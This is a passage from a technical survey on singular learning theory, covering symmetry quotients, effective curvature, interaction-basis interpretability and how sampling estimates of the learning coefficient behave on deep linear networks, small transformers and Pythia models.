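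At a balanced factorisation with d = 8, k = 4 and rank 2, changes to any of the 32 entries of the unused columns also have length zero, although only 8 of these directions follow the orbit. The metric then fails to separate weights that compute different functions. Choosing another metric cannot fully repair the quotient either. In the two-weight network, (1, ε) and (ε, 1) lie on the same orbit for every positive ε. As ε shrinks, this orbit comes arbitrarily close to both (1, 0) and (0, 1), which lie on different orbits. Any distance between orbits that varies continuously with the weights must therefore be zero between these two orbits.

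Dong and Cheng avoid these cases by restricting the theory to regular weight settings, where only orbit directions leave the outputs unchanged to first order. The remaining settings form finitely many smooth pieces under mild conditions, but the theory of curvature doesn't cover them.

### Effective curvature

On the regular part of the quotient, Dong and Cheng define an effective Hessian, which measures the curvature of the loss relative to the metric. In coordinates z for a set of representatives, its entries before this comparison with the metric are

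∂²L/∂zᵢ∂zⱼ − Σₖ Γᵏᵢⱼ ∂L/∂zₖ,

where the numbers Γ correct for the way the metric varies from place to place. At a critical point the gradient is zero, so the correction disappears.

For the two-weight loss (ab − 1)², with inputs whose mean square is 1, the length of a small change in the weights is the size of the change it causes in ab. With lengths measured this way, the effective curvature is 2 at every solution, whereas the ordinary Hessian's non-zero eigenvalue is 4 at (a, b) = (1, 1) and about 200 at (10, 0.1).

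However, this invariance removes more than the effect of the symmetry. When a network fits its data exactly under mean squared error, the Hessian is twice the matrix that defines the metric. All the effective eigenvalues are then 2, so they can't be used to compare the sharpness of exact fits.

The effective Hessian doesn't determine the speed of ordinary training either. Dong and Cheng prove that gradient flow under their own metric converges at a rate set by the effective curvature, but ordinary gradient flow uses a different metric. In the two-weight network, their flow changes the product ab equally fast at (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) for the same error, while ordinary gradient flow changes it about 50 times faster at (10, 0.1) than at (1, 1).

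### Experiments with quadratic networks

Dong and Cheng ran all their experiments on small networks with squared activations and no biases, trained on synthetic data. Such a network computes

f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ(wᵢ · x)² = xᵀQx, where Q = Σᵢ aᵢwᵢwᵢᵀ.

In one experiment, rescaling and permuting the hidden units of a trained network left the Hessian with respect to Q unchanged to numerical precision, although rescaling changed the eigenvalues of the ordinary Hessian. The Hessian with respect to Q had to stay the same because neither transformation changes Q, so the result mainly illustrates the theory.

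A second experiment compared curvature with the speed of training over a few steps of gradient descent on a classification task. Measures of the size of the curvature with respect to Q, such as the trace of the Hessian, tracked the speed more consistently than the condition number of the ordinary Hessian did. A condition number measures how uneven the curvature is, not how large, so some of the difference may come from comparing different kinds of quantities.

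Dong and Cheng also trained networks on fewer examples than Q has independent entries. Different random starts led to different matrices Q that nearly fitted the data. The norm of the weights was a poor way to compare these solutions because it varied along a single orbit. The norm and singular values of Q described how the functions differed. Dong and Cheng don't claim that training minimises any particular norm of Q.

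The general theory doesn't quite fit the model in these experiments. It counts only rescalings and permutations as symmetries, but two squared units have a further one:

x₁² + x₂² = ((x₁ + x₂)/√2)² + ((x₁ − x₂)/√2)².

With m units and d inputs, where m ≤ d, removing the rescaling symmetry leaves md of the m(d + 1) parameters. The set of rank-m matrices Q has only md − m(m − 1)/2 dimensions. Every network with two or more units therefore has extra flat directions, and none of its weight settings is regular by Dong and Cheng's definition. Using Q avoids the problem because Q is also invariant under the extra symmetries, but most networks have no such simple invariant.

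### Fewer parameters, the same λ

Near a solution with a discrete stabiliser, the earlier orbit coordinates turn the loss into a reduced loss with D − g variables and the same λ. Moving to the quotient lowers only the nominal number of parameters, because the symmetry had already lowered λ in the original weight space.

The symmetry-reduced count N = D − g therefore equals the effective parameter count 2λ only if the Hessian of the reduced loss has full rank at the solution. If its rank r is less than N, the earlier bound λ ≤ (N + r)/4 gives 2λ ≤ (N + r)/2 < N.

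The attention head with d = 8 and k = 4 has 64 weights and shows how the two counts separate:

| Solution | Orbit dimension | Symmetry-reduced count | Effective count, 2λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| C has rank 4 | 16 | 48 | 48 |
| C has rank 2, A has rank 4 | 16 | 48 | 40 |
| C has rank 2, balanced factorisation | 12 | 52 | 39 |

In the second row, the symmetry acts freely and we can remove it completely. If we turn the top four rows of A into the identity, 16 entries of A and 32 of B remain, for a total of 48. But B has rank 2, so 8 independent changes to the remaining entries of A have no effect on the product, which leaves 40 that do. These 8 flat directions come from the particular solution, and no choice of representatives for the symmetry removes them.

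Higher-order flatness also remains. Shirodkar proves that a dead direction keeps its order, measured by how the Fisher value grows, in the quotient by any continuous symmetry of the loss.

### Counting parameters at a finite tolerance

Bushnaq and colleagues propose to remove all the freedom in the weights, including freedom that exists only on the training data. They measure this freedom with the behavioural loss described earlier. For a trained network with weights w₀, it is

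L_B(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖f(xᵢ; w) − f(xᵢ; w₀)‖².

For language models, they suggest replacing the squared difference with a divergence between predicted probabilities.

The behavioural loss has been said never to have a lower learning coefficient than the training loss, because matching every output is a stricter requirement than matching the average error. It is stricter, but the conclusion doesn't always follow. Take the one-weight model f = w² with a target of −1. The training loss is (w² + 1)², which exceeds its minimum by 2w² + w⁴, so its λ is 1/2. The behavioural loss relative to that minimum, w₀ = 0, is w⁴, so its λ is 1/4. The two coefficients are equal when the network fits its squared-error targets exactly.

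Real networks also contain small imperfections. In transformers trained on modular addition, for instance, researchers can improve the loss by removing some components. Bushnaq and colleagues want to ignore differences of this size, so they keep the tolerance ε finite. If V(ε) is the volume of weights whose behavioural loss is below ε, they define

λ_B(ε) = d log V(ε) / d log ε, N_eff(ε) = 2λ_B(ε).

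This λ_B(ε) is the slope of V on a log-log plot at one tolerance, and λ is its limit as ε goes to zero.

Their example is the loss c²w² + w⁴, where c is small. The two terms are equal at w = c, where each is c⁴, so the quadratic term takes over when ε falls to around c⁴. Well above that scale, the low-loss interval has length 2ε^(1/4) and N_eff is 1/2. Well below it, the length is 2√ε/c and N_eff is 1. Solving for the ends of the interval gives the exact result

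N_eff(ε) = ½(1 + 1/√(1 + 4ε/c⁴)).

With c = 0.1, the effective count is 0.52 at ε = 0.01, 0.72 at ε = 0.0001 and 0.99 at ε = 0.000001. The paper gives the threshold as c^(1/4), which would be 0.56, and the length at small ε as 2√ε/c². Both formulas appear to be minor mistakes, but they don't affect the two limiting values of λ.

Bushnaq and colleagues say that choosing ε is an open problem. For training runs that differ only in their random seed, they suggest setting ε close to the variation between runs. The effective count also depends on the size of the neighbourhood. For the loss c²w² with |w| at most 1, every allowed value of w has loss below ε once ε exceeds c², so the effective count drops from 1 to 0. A neighbourhood ten times as wide would raise that threshold a hundredfold.

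One conjecture is that a fully invariant representation of a network, accurate up to the noise scale ε, would need N_eff(ε) parameters. This can't be literally true at every singular solution. A dead squared unit has λ = 1/4, so its N_eff tends to 1/2, but the number of parameters must be an integer. In the small attention head with a balanced product of rank 2, N_eff tends to 39, yet 28 numbers are enough to specify the product once we know its rank. The other 11 come from the unused columns, which add to λ because nearby weights can make them active. N_eff is therefore easier to defend as a measure of how precisely the weights must be specified than as the length of the shortest description of the function.

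### The interaction basis

As a step towards an invariant representation, Bushnaq and colleagues proposed the interaction basis, a new set of axes for each layer's activations. It removes flat directions that come from linear dependence among activations or backpropagated gradients, but not those that come from ReLU units that always fire together.

Removing the redundancy in a network's weights should make the network easier to interpret, because redundant weights can hide which parts affect each other. For example, if one activation in a layer is always a linear combination of the others, we can disconnect it from the next layer and adjust the others' outgoing weights to compensate. Each free direction in the weights lets us set one connection to zero.

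The basis for a layer takes two steps:

1. Rotate the activations onto their principal components, the perpendicular directions in which they vary most. Drop components with almost no variation, and rescale the rest to have variance 1.
2. Rotate again to the directions that most affect the network's output, as measured by gradients over the dataset. Drop directions with almost no effect, and scale the others by the size of their effect.

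An invertible change of basis in the layer, with the matching correction to the next weight matrix, changes the result by reflections at most. If several directions have exactly the same effect on the output, the method does not determine the rotation among them. Equal singular values cause the same ambiguity in a balanced factorisation. In a linear network, the method amounts to a singular value decomposition of each layer.

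To derive the method, Bushnaq and colleagues assume that one can average activations and gradients separately, and that flat directions mostly lie within one layer. They call these strong assumptions.

### Tests on small networks and language models

*The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) tests a version that needs less computation, using each layer's effect on the next layer instead of on the final output, and compares it with principal components alone. For both bases, the paper estimates how strongly each feature (a direction in the basis) affects each feature in the next layer, then removes the weakest connections until performance falls below a set threshold.

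They trained five transformers to add numbers modulo 113. Across the five models, they counted about 14 features in the middle layer that were irrelevant to the output when they used principal components, and 3 when they used the new basis. The new basis needed fewer connections across the attention layer in all five models, but across the feed-forward layer in only three. Its features weren't consistently easier to interpret.

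The clearest gains came from five small fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10, which were weak, with an accuracy of at most 48.4%. The new basis needed fewer connections in every layer of every network, and about 25 between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points. It also isolated a single direction in each layer that separated animals from vehicles, whereas principal components spread this distinction over several directions. Setting this direction to its average value for the correct category raised accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%. The intervention uses the true label, so the gain doesn't represent a better classifier, but it does support the interpretation that the direction separates animals from vehicles.

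The method brought little benefit for language models. In GPT-2 small, the first four directions tracked a token's position in the text, but principal component analysis found much the same directions. Most of the other directions that Bushnaq and colleagues examined had no clear meaning. They could remove 80% to 95% of the connections in either basis before the loss rose by 0.1, and the new basis had only a small and noisy advantage. In the much smaller TinyStories-1M, the new basis consistently needed fewer connections across the attention and feed-forward layers. They conclude that the method in its current form isn't applicable to large language models.

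One possible reason is that the basis can't contain more features than the layer has dimensions. If language models store features in superposition, no rotation of the activations can give every feature its own axis. The experiments compared features and connections without measuring N_eff(ε), so they don't test the conjecture about how many parameters an invariant representation needs.

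## How sampling estimates treat flat directions

Nobody can calculate the learning coefficient λ exactly for most networks, so researchers estimate it by sampling weights near a solution and measuring how much the loss rises. The estimate depends on several settings that don't appear in the definition of λ and that determine which slightly curved directions count as flat.

### From volume to average loss

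Lau and colleagues start from a trained solution w* and sample weights with a probability density proportional to

exp(−nβLₙ(w) − (γ/2)|w − w*|²).

Here n is the number of examples, and β is an inverse temperature: the larger it is, the more strongly the samples favour low loss. The last term acts as a spring of strength γ that pulls the weights back towards w*. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ(E[Lₙ(w)] − Lₙ(w*)),

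where E averages over the samples.

This works because of the volume law. Without the spring, and with m = 1, the weights whose loss is less than ε above the minimum fill a volume cε^λ. The volume with an excess loss close to ε is then proportional to ε^(λ−1), and the sampling density there is proportional to exp(−nβε). The excess loss therefore follows a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ), and multiplying this mean by nβ gives λ.

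Watanabe proved that, under the usual technical conditions, the estimate for a bounded region without a spring is unbiased in the limit of large n if β shrinks like 1/log n. The standard choice is β = 1/log n. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the limit is the same with the spring, for suitable γ.

### The sampling algorithm

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) draws the samples by adding random noise to gradient descent:

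1. Start at w = w*.
2. Draw a random batch of examples and record its loss at the current weights.
3. Compute the gradient g of the batch loss.
4. Change the weights by −(η/2)[nβg + γ(w − w*)], where η is the step size, and add independent normal noise of variance η to each weight.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 thousands of times. Discard the early losses, average the rest, subtract the loss at w* and multiply by nβ.

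The noise spreads the weights out until the gradient and the spring balance it. Stopping before then gives an estimate that is too low, so Lau and colleagues recommend running the sampler until the recorded loss stops rising. Steps that are too large cause numerical errors and estimates that are too high. To detect this, they compute the probability that an exact sampler would accept each step, and adjust the step size η until the average is between 0.9 and 0.95.

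### The contribution of one direction

Suppose the loss along some direction is ½hx², where h is the curvature. The sampling density is then proportional to exp(−(nβh + γ)x²/2), which is a normal distribution with variance 1/(nβh + γ). The average excess loss is h/(2(nβh + γ)), so the direction contributes

nβh / (2(nβh + γ))

to the estimate. In a quadratic model, the contributions of the Hessian's eigenvectors add up. The same result follows from a more general formula that Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, derives for solutions that need not be exact minima.

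An exactly flat direction correctly contributes 0 to the estimate, and a very steep one correctly contributes 1/2. Each straight symmetry direction therefore lowers the estimate by the correct amount. The estimate is inaccurate for directions between these extremes. A direction with curvature h = γ/(nβ) contributes 1/4, and directions with much less curvature are counted as nearly flat although they are not.

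Urdshals and colleagues estimated λ for the Pythia language models, which have up to 6.9 billion parameters. They used nβ = 30 and γ = 300 for these models, which puts the crossover at h = 10. The table compares these settings with a smaller γ at the same nβ.

| Curvature h | Contribution, γ = 300 | Contribution, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 0.045 | 0.484 |
| 10 | 0.250 | 0.498 |
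| 100 | 0.455 | 0.500 |
| 1,000 | 0.495 | 0.500 |

A million directions with a curvature of 1 would add 500,000 to λ but only about 45,000 to the estimate with the stronger spring. Under the rule β = 1/log n, nβ = 30 corresponds to a dataset of about 150 examples, so estimates made with these settings describe the loss at a fairly coarse tolerance.

Higher-order flatness is even harder to detect. For the loss a²b² at the origin, λ is 1/2. With γ = 300, the spring limits the variance of a and b to about 1/300 each, so the estimate is only nβ/γ², or 0.0003. The estimate is too low even with a weak spring. Cai shows that it approaches 1/2 at a rate of 1/log(16nβ/γ²), up to a constant in the denominator, so with nβ = 10,000 and γ = 1/4 it is still about 0.43.

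Run length also limits how far the weights can spread. Along a flat direction, the variance after T steps is at most about ηT. A direction contributes fully only if nβh + γ is well above 1/(ηT), so a short run has much the same effect as a strong spring. In the largest tests on deep linear networks, described below, γ was 1, η was 2 × 10⁻⁸ and T was 50,000, so 1/(ηT) was 1,000. The number of steps therefore restricted the weights far more than the spring did. With a million examples, nβ is about 72,000, so directions with a curvature well below 0.014 would have counted as nearly flat.

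### Different estimates for the same function

λ is the same at every point of an orbit, because a symmetry is a smooth, invertible change of variables. The estimate need not be, because the spring measures distance in the original weights. Take the two-weight loss (ab − 1)² with nβ = 30 and γ = 300. At (1, 1), where the curvature across the orbit is 4, the formula gives 0.14. At (10, 0.1), where it is about 200, the formula gives 0.48, although λ is 1/2 at both points.

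The step size η causes a similar problem, because SGLD is stable only if η is below 4/(nβh + γ), where h is the largest curvature. This limit is about 0.0095 at (1, 1) and 0.0006 at (10, 0.1), so a step size that works at (1, 1) can make the sampler diverge at (10, 0.1).

Orbits also bend, which can push the estimate above λ. Consider

f(x) = (w₁² + w₂² + ⋯ + w₁₀₁²)x

with a target of x. The loss is (|w|² − 1)², its solutions form a sphere with 100 flat directions, and λ is 1/2. For nβ = 30 and γ = 300, the quadratic formula gives 0.22. But if only the spring restrained the weights, each would have a variance of 1/300, which would raise the average of |w|² by 101/300, or about 0.34. Most of this movement is along straight tangents that leave the sphere. The loss pulls the weights part of the way back, and the resulting estimate is about 1.2. Raising nβ to 3,000 brings it down to about 0.55.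 A single bent direction has little effect, but a large network has many of them.

A preconditioner, which gives each weight its own step size, can help with badly scaled weights. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, rescaled two neighbouring layers of small ReLU networks by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude. The estimates stayed the same up to statistical error, but Furman and Lau had set the preconditioner by hand from the known rescaling factor. Nobody knows the right factors for a trained network in advance, so the sampler has to estimate them. A fixed preconditioner also changes how the sampler moves but not the distribution it is meant to sample, so it can't by itself make the spring independent of the coordinates.

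This matters when researchers compare training runs. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with different training settings, using five random seeds for each. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum gave lower estimates of λ and higher test accuracy, although the training loss reached zero in most runs. These settings may lead to simpler solutions, but a high learning rate can also move the weights to a flatter point on the same orbit, where the estimate can be lower although λ is unchanged. The sampler settings in this experiment would have undercounted directions with curvature well below about 0.4, so a change in sharpness could account for part of the trend.

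### Tests on deep linear networks

Deep linear networks are the main test of these estimates, because exact values of λ are available for them. Furman and Lau generated networks at six sizes from about 1,000 to 100 million parameters, with up to 40 layers and widths of up to 3,000. They drew the weights at random and lowered the rank of each matrix with probability 1/2. They used each network's outputs on 100,000 or a million random inputs as the labels, so the network's own weights were an exact solution. They ran SGLD from those weights for 10,000 to 50,000 steps and averaged the last 10% of the losses.

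The estimates closely followed the theoretical values over the whole range. The comparison used 54 networks at the largest size and 93 to 100 at each of the others. The estimates remained accurate when Furman and Lau first trained a network with SGD and started the sampler from the trained weights. In a separate test on a small ReLU network, SGLD gave almost exactly the same results as a slower sampler that uses the full dataset at every step.

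The comparison's one weakness was that the theoretical value was the global learning coefficient, and a randomly generated solution can have a larger local one. Furman and Lau expected the two to be close but did not know that they were. Hitchcock and Hoogland removed this uncertainty by building solutions whose local coefficients they could calculate. They tested the most degenerate solutions in networks of about 100,000 to 100 million parameters, and more typical solutions in networks of up to about 10,000. A random change of basis in every layer made the weights look less artificial without changing λ.

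One study compared five samplers by their relative error, (λ − λ̂)/λ. Every sampler had an average error near zero at some step size. But at the step sizes where plain SGLD was most accurate on average, a significant share of its runs diverged. Two versions of SGLD that adapt the step size of each weight, based on the optimisers RMSProp and Adam, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and had a better combination of average error and spread.

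For many studies, it is enough to know which of two solutions has the larger λ. Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore also measured how often the estimates ranked a pair of networks correctly. The two adaptive samplers again did better over a wider range of step sizes. Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer the RMSProp version because its failures are easy to notice. When the step size is too large, its estimates jump to orders of magnitude above D/2, the highest possible value of λ, whereas the Adam version's estimates get worse gradually.

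Accuracy also depended on the type of solution. Plain SGLD's estimates were accurate at typical solutions but consistently too low at the most degenerate ones. The adaptive samplers' estimates were somewhat too high at typical solutions. Such systematic errors could distort a comparison between two solutions of the same network if one is more degenerate than the other.

No existing theorem explains why the samplers work as well as they do. The loss of a linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, and its gradient grows too fast for the standard convergence guarantees to apply. For example, with the loss x⁴ and no noise or pull toward the starting point, one step multiplies x by 1 − 2ηnβx². If |x| is above 1/√(ηnβ), this factor is below −1, so |x| grows with every step. A smaller η raises this threshold but does not remove it.

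Success on linear networks may not carry over to other models. Furman and Lau tested networks with random weights and inputs from −10 to 10, so most directions were probably either exactly flat or very steep, and the estimator handles both well. Trained ReLU networks have many directions with small but non-zero curvature, and the estimator's settings matter most for these. Hitchcock and Hoogland found that the RMSProp version gave more consistent estimates than plain SGLD for attention heads in a four-layer transformer, but nobody knows the true values for those heads. Urdshals and colleagues have the same problem with much larger transformers, and use the models' compressibility as an independent check.

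### Correcting for slope and batch noise

The formula for λ̂ assumes that w* is a minimum. In the middle of training it usually isn't, so the sampler can find weights with a lower loss than w*. For a linear loss with gradient g, Cai shows that the estimate is −(nβ)²|g|²/γ, which is always negative.

Cai's method uses the variance of the loss instead of its mean. The gamma distribution from earlier has variance λ/(nβ)², so (nβ)² times the variance also gives λ, and the loss at w* is no longer needed. This idea comes from earlier work by Toru Imai. In the quadratic model, a direction at a minimum contributes

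½(nβh / (nβh + γ))²,

which is 1/8 at the crossover instead of 1/4. The variance method therefore discounts slightly curved directions even more heavily.

It is also very sensitive to noise, because the loss on a small batch varies even when the weights stay fixed. Cai evaluates each set of weights on several independent batches, estimates this noise from the differences between them, and subtracts it. The result is provably an unbiased estimate of how much the true loss varied along the sampler's path. For the loss x² with artificial noise, the uncorrected estimate of λ was 6.83 and the corrected one was 0.58. The true λ is 1/2, and the expected value at that step size was 0.55.

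Cai then followed five small image classifiers through 100 passes over MNIST:

| Passes over the data | Estimate from the mean | Variance, uncorrected | Variance, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3,161 | 3,084 | 1,385 |
| 40 | 253 | 801 | 180 |
| 100 | 373 | 559 | 228 |

Noise made up 77.5% of the uncorrected variance after 40 passes. Removing it changed the later trend from a fall to a rise in all five networks. But the corrected values aren't estimates of λ alone, because a slope adds (nβ)²|g|²/γ to the variance and subtracts the same amount from the estimate based on the mean. When Cai removed the part of the variation that a straight slope would produce, the later rise did not reliably remain. The size of the rise also depended on the spring's strength.

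### Estimates restricted to part of a network

Researchers can also freeze most of the weights and sample only a chosen group, such as one attention head. This shows where the complexity of a network lies, but the results for separate groups need not add up to the estimate for the whole. Suppose the query and key matrices A and B both have rank k, and the loss depends on every entry of their product. With B frozen, A has dk free weights and no symmetry, so its restricted coefficient is dk/2, and the same holds for B with A frozen. For d = 768 and k = 64, these sum to 49,152, but the joint coefficient is 47,104. Sampling each matrix separately misses the k² symmetry directions, because moving along them requires changing both matrices.

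Estimates restricted to a single dead unit can even be negative. Take a tanh unit with one incoming weight a and one outgoing weight b, both zero. If the unit could still reduce the error, the loss near this point contains a term −cab with c ≠ 0. Its curvatures are c and −c, so the point is a saddle. Adding the contributions of the two directions gives

−(nβc)² / (γ² − (nβc)²),

provided that nβ|c| is less than γ. With nβ = 30, γ = 300 and c = 5, the estimate is −1/3. Gradient noise or weight decay can hold a unit at such a saddle, as described earlier, so a dead unit in a trained network need not be at a minimum of the loss that the sampler uses.

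The learning coefficient λ is never negative, so a negative estimate must be wrong. In an estimate for the whole network, positive contributions from other directions can hide such an error.

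## Symmetry-reduced counts compared with measured learning coefficients

An estimate of 2λ can fall below the symmetry-reduced count because of further degeneracy or errors in the estimate. For large language models, the gap is huge. Removing the continuous symmetries of Pythia-6.9B leaves over 99% of its parameters, while published estimates of λ for the Pythia models are in the hundreds. This gap doesn't measure how degenerate the model is, because the sampler settings used for those estimates could not have produced a number in the billions.

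### The continuous symmetries of Pythia-6.9B

Pythia is a family of open language models with checkpoints from throughout training. Its 6.9B version has 32 layers, an internal width of 4,096 and 32 attention heads per layer, according to the model card *pythia 6.9b*. This gives 32 × 32 = 1,024 heads, each of width 4,096/32 = 128. The model has 6,444,163,072 parameters outside its embedding matrices and about 6.86 billion in total.

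| Symmetry | Calculation | Directions |
|---|---|---|
| Change of basis between value and output matrices | 1,024 × 128² | 16,777,216 |
| Change of basis between query and key matrices | at most 1,024 × 128² | 16,777,216 |
| Rotation of the residual stream | 4,096 × 4,095 / 2 | 8,386,560 |
| Total | | 41,940,992 |

The query-key figure is an upper limit because Pythia's position encodings, which act between the two matrices, rule out some changes of basis. Even with this upper limit, the total is only 0.61% of all parameters. The symmetry-reduced count is about 6.82 billion, and the ceiling on λ is 3.41 billion.

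Biases and layer normalisation add smaller redundancies. For example, a head's attention probabilities add up to 1, so changing its value bias shifts its output by a fixed vector, which the output bias can cancel. This gives 128 directions per head, or 131,072 across all heads. Together, the bias and layer normalisation redundancies come to roughly 2.5 million directions, which would raise the share to about 0.65%.

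The share is small because most of the weights have no continuous symmetry of their own. The feed-forward layers hold 4.3 billion weights, and their GELU units can't be rescaled as ReLU units can. Even if they were ReLU units, rescaling would add only 524,288 directions. For a transformer of this design with H heads per layer and L layers, the symmetries in the table make up about

1/(6H) + 1/(24L)

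of the parameters outside the embeddings, so the share shrinks further as models gain heads and layers.

### Why the estimates can't reach the ceiling

Urdshals and colleagues say their learning coefficient estimates for the Pythia models are on the order of hundreds, and they list these unrealistic values among the problems with current practice. For Pythia-6.9B, the symmetry ceiling is about ten million times higher than the estimates.

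The estimate is nβ times the average rise in loss during sampling, with nβ = 30 in these experiments. For the estimate to be 3.41 billion, the sampled networks would need an average loss about 10⁸ nats per token above that of the trained model. A model that gives equal probability to each of its roughly 50,000 tokens has a loss of about 10.8 nats per token. If sampling reduced Pythia to uniform guessing, the estimate would be at most 325. A model that gives the correct tokens even lower probability could have a higher loss, but a loss ten million times higher is very unlikely.

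An estimate of 100 already corresponds to an average rise in loss of 3.3 nats, which means that the geometric mean probability of the correct token falls by a factor of 28. The learning coefficient, however, is defined in the limit as the loss tolerance goes to zero.

A model with no degeneracy beyond its symmetries could give the same result. If the loss had curvature 9 × 10⁻⁷ in each of the 6.82 billion directions that remain after removing the symmetries, λ would be 3.41 billion, but the sampler, with a spring strength of γ = 300, would return about 300.

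Smaller transformers have the same problem. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tracked estimates of λ during the training of two small models. One is a language model with two attention layers and no feed-forward layers. The other receives examples of a linear function and predicts its next value. The last column of the table gives nβ times the loss of an uninformed guess. For the language models this guess is uniform over tokens, and for the regression model it is zero.

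| Model | Parameters | Symmetry directions | Symmetry ceiling on λ | nβ | Estimate for an uninformed guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.86 billion | 41.9 million | 3.41 billion | 30 | 325 |
| Two-layer language model | about 3 million | 65,408 | about 1.5 million | 21.7 | 185 |
| Regression transformer | about 50,000 | about 6,100 | about 22,000 | 66.7 | 275 |

The researchers chose these settings for practical reasons. With the standard choice, β = 1/log n, nβ grows with the dataset, so the sampler needs smaller steps. Hoogland and colleagues explain that smaller steps let the gradient overwhelm the random noise, so the sampler needs larger batches and longer runs. They therefore calculated nβ from the batch size instead of the dataset size.

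### Three parts of the gap

Let λ_res be the value that a perfect sampler would return at the chosen nβ and γ. The gap between the symmetry ceiling and the estimate λ̂ is then

(D − g)/2 − λ̂ = [(D − g)/2 − λ] + [λ − λ_res] + [λ_res − λ̂].

The term (D − g)/2 − λ is true degeneracy, which includes dead units, lost rank and dependence among activations on the data. Nobody knows how large it is for Pythia, but some familiar sources are too small to explain the gap. If the query-key product of every head had only half its maximum rank, λ would fall by about 130 million, or 4% of the ceiling, according to the earlier formula for rank-deficient heads. For λ to be in the hundreds, almost every direction in the feed-forward and embedding matrices would also have to be exactly flat or flat to a very high order.

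Fine-tuning results may not be evidence of such extreme degeneracy. Urdshals and colleagues cite a finding that adjusting 200 parameters was enough to fine-tune RoBERTa, a language model with 335 million parameters, to 90% of its full performance on a task. This measures how few directions are needed to learn a new task, not how many are free at the original solution, and they consider the relation between the two unclear.

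The difference λ − λ_res comes mainly from directions whose curvature is small but not zero. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) shows this effect by fitting polynomials of degree up to about 1,000 to 500 data points and estimating λ for each. A polynomial of degree d has d + 1 coefficients and no weight symmetries, so λ should be (d + 1)/2 as long as the data determine all the coefficients. The estimates were lower, and they fell further when the inputs came from a narrower interval.

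Lakkapragada suggests that different polynomials can agree on a restricted interval, which would make the model singular. But two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points, so restricting the inputs to an interval creates no exact degeneracy. Small curvature is a better explanation. If the inputs are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, the squared error has a curvature of only 9 × 10⁻⁸ along the coefficient of x¹⁰. With γ = 1, as in the experiment, and the standard β for 500 examples, this coefficient would add about 0.000004 to the estimate instead of 1/2. (Above degree 499, there are more coefficients than examples, so some directions really are flat for that dataset.)

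The difference λ_res − λ̂ is sampling error, caused by runs that are too short, steps that are too large or starting weights that aren't at a minimum. Urdshals and colleagues used four runs per checkpoint, with 200 steps each for models below a billion parameters and 100 for larger ones. The step size fell from 10⁻³ for the smallest model to 3 × 10⁻⁶ for the largest. In plain SGLD, these settings would limit the variance of a weight to about 0.2 in the smallest model and 0.0003 in the largest. Their sampler also adapts the step size of each weight, so the actual variances differ, but the estimates for different model sizes still don't have the same resolution. They therefore compare only checkpoints of the same model, with the same settings.

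Varying nβ would help separate these parts, because raising it at fixed γ increases the contribution of slightly curved directions but not of exactly flat ones. Urdshals and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Chen and Murfet that the temperature sets how finely the sampler resolves the loss landscape, but they say the effect is not yet fully understood.

### A case where the counts agree

When most directions are either steep or exactly flat, the symmetry-reduced count and the estimate can be close. Lakkapragada also trained linear networks with 100 inputs, r hidden units and 100 outputs, on data from a network of the same kind. Such a network has 200r weights and r² symmetry directions. If the true product has rank r, λ is exactly half the difference, or 100r − r²/2. The curve fitted to the estimates had the terms 87.342r − 0.429r², which give the last column of this table:

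| Hidden units | Weights | Symmetry directions | Exact λ | Fitted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,000 | 100 | 950 | 831 |
| 50 | 10,000 | 2,500 | 3,750 | 3,295 |
| 100 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 4,444 |

The estimates are 11% to 13% too low at every size, but they clearly reflect the symmetry. With 100 hidden units, half the weights are redundant, and the estimate is less than half of the 10,000 expected for a regular model with the same number of weights.

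Lakkapragada was surprised that learning coefficient estimates for ReLU autoencoders, which compress their inputs through r units and then reconstruct them, rose almost exactly linearly with r. The matrices on either side of this bottleneck have 128r weights each, so the parameter count also rises linearly. This makes the result less surprising but doesn't explain the slope.

### How well quantisation tests the estimates

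The main compression test that Urdshals and colleagues used to check their estimates was quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer possible values:

1. Choose a range from −m to m and move any weight outside it to the nearest end.
2. Round every weight to the nearest of a set of evenly spaced values that includes zero.
3. Search for the m that gives the lowest loss with this number of values.
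4. Find the smallest number of values that keeps the rise in loss within 0.5 nats per token.

The tolerance was set at 0.5 because the loss began to climb steeply at about that point, and other tolerances gave similar results. A model that needs more values is harder to compress.

A rough argument links this number to λ. Rounding D weights to a grid with spacing s divides the weight space into cells of volume s^D. If a cell must be no larger than the low-loss region, whose volume is about ε^λ, each weight needs about

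(λ/D) log₂(1/ε)

bits. A higher λ should therefore make a model harder to compress.

The data fit this prediction well. Linear fits between the critical number of values and the estimated λ had an R² of at least 0.98 for selected ranges of checkpoints between steps 2,000 and 90,000. Urdshals and colleagues left some checkpoints out of the fits and excluded later ones altogether because the original training runs appeared unstable.

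But the argument behind the formula only compares volumes, and Urdshals and colleagues call it less formal than their main theorem. The argument fails for the loss x² with a second weight y that has no effect. There λ is 1/2 and D is 2, so the formula gives ¼ log₂(1/ε) bits per weight. But an evenly spaced grid gives both weights the same precision, and x needs ½ log₂(1/ε) bits. Such a grid can't save bits along flat directions, including those that come from a symmetry.

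Average curvature could produce the correlation without any degeneracy. Rounding to a grid with spacing s adds an error with variance of about s²/12 to each weight, which raises a quadratic loss by roughly s² tr(H)/24, where tr(H) is the trace of the Hessian. If most directions have curvature well below γ/(nβ), which is 10 in these experiments, λ̂ is roughly nβ tr(H)/(2γ). The loss increase and λ̂ then both grow with the trace, even in a regular model. This calculation ignores the adaptive steps and assumes the loss stays quadratic, so it is only a possible explanation. Measuring the trace at the same checkpoints would test it.

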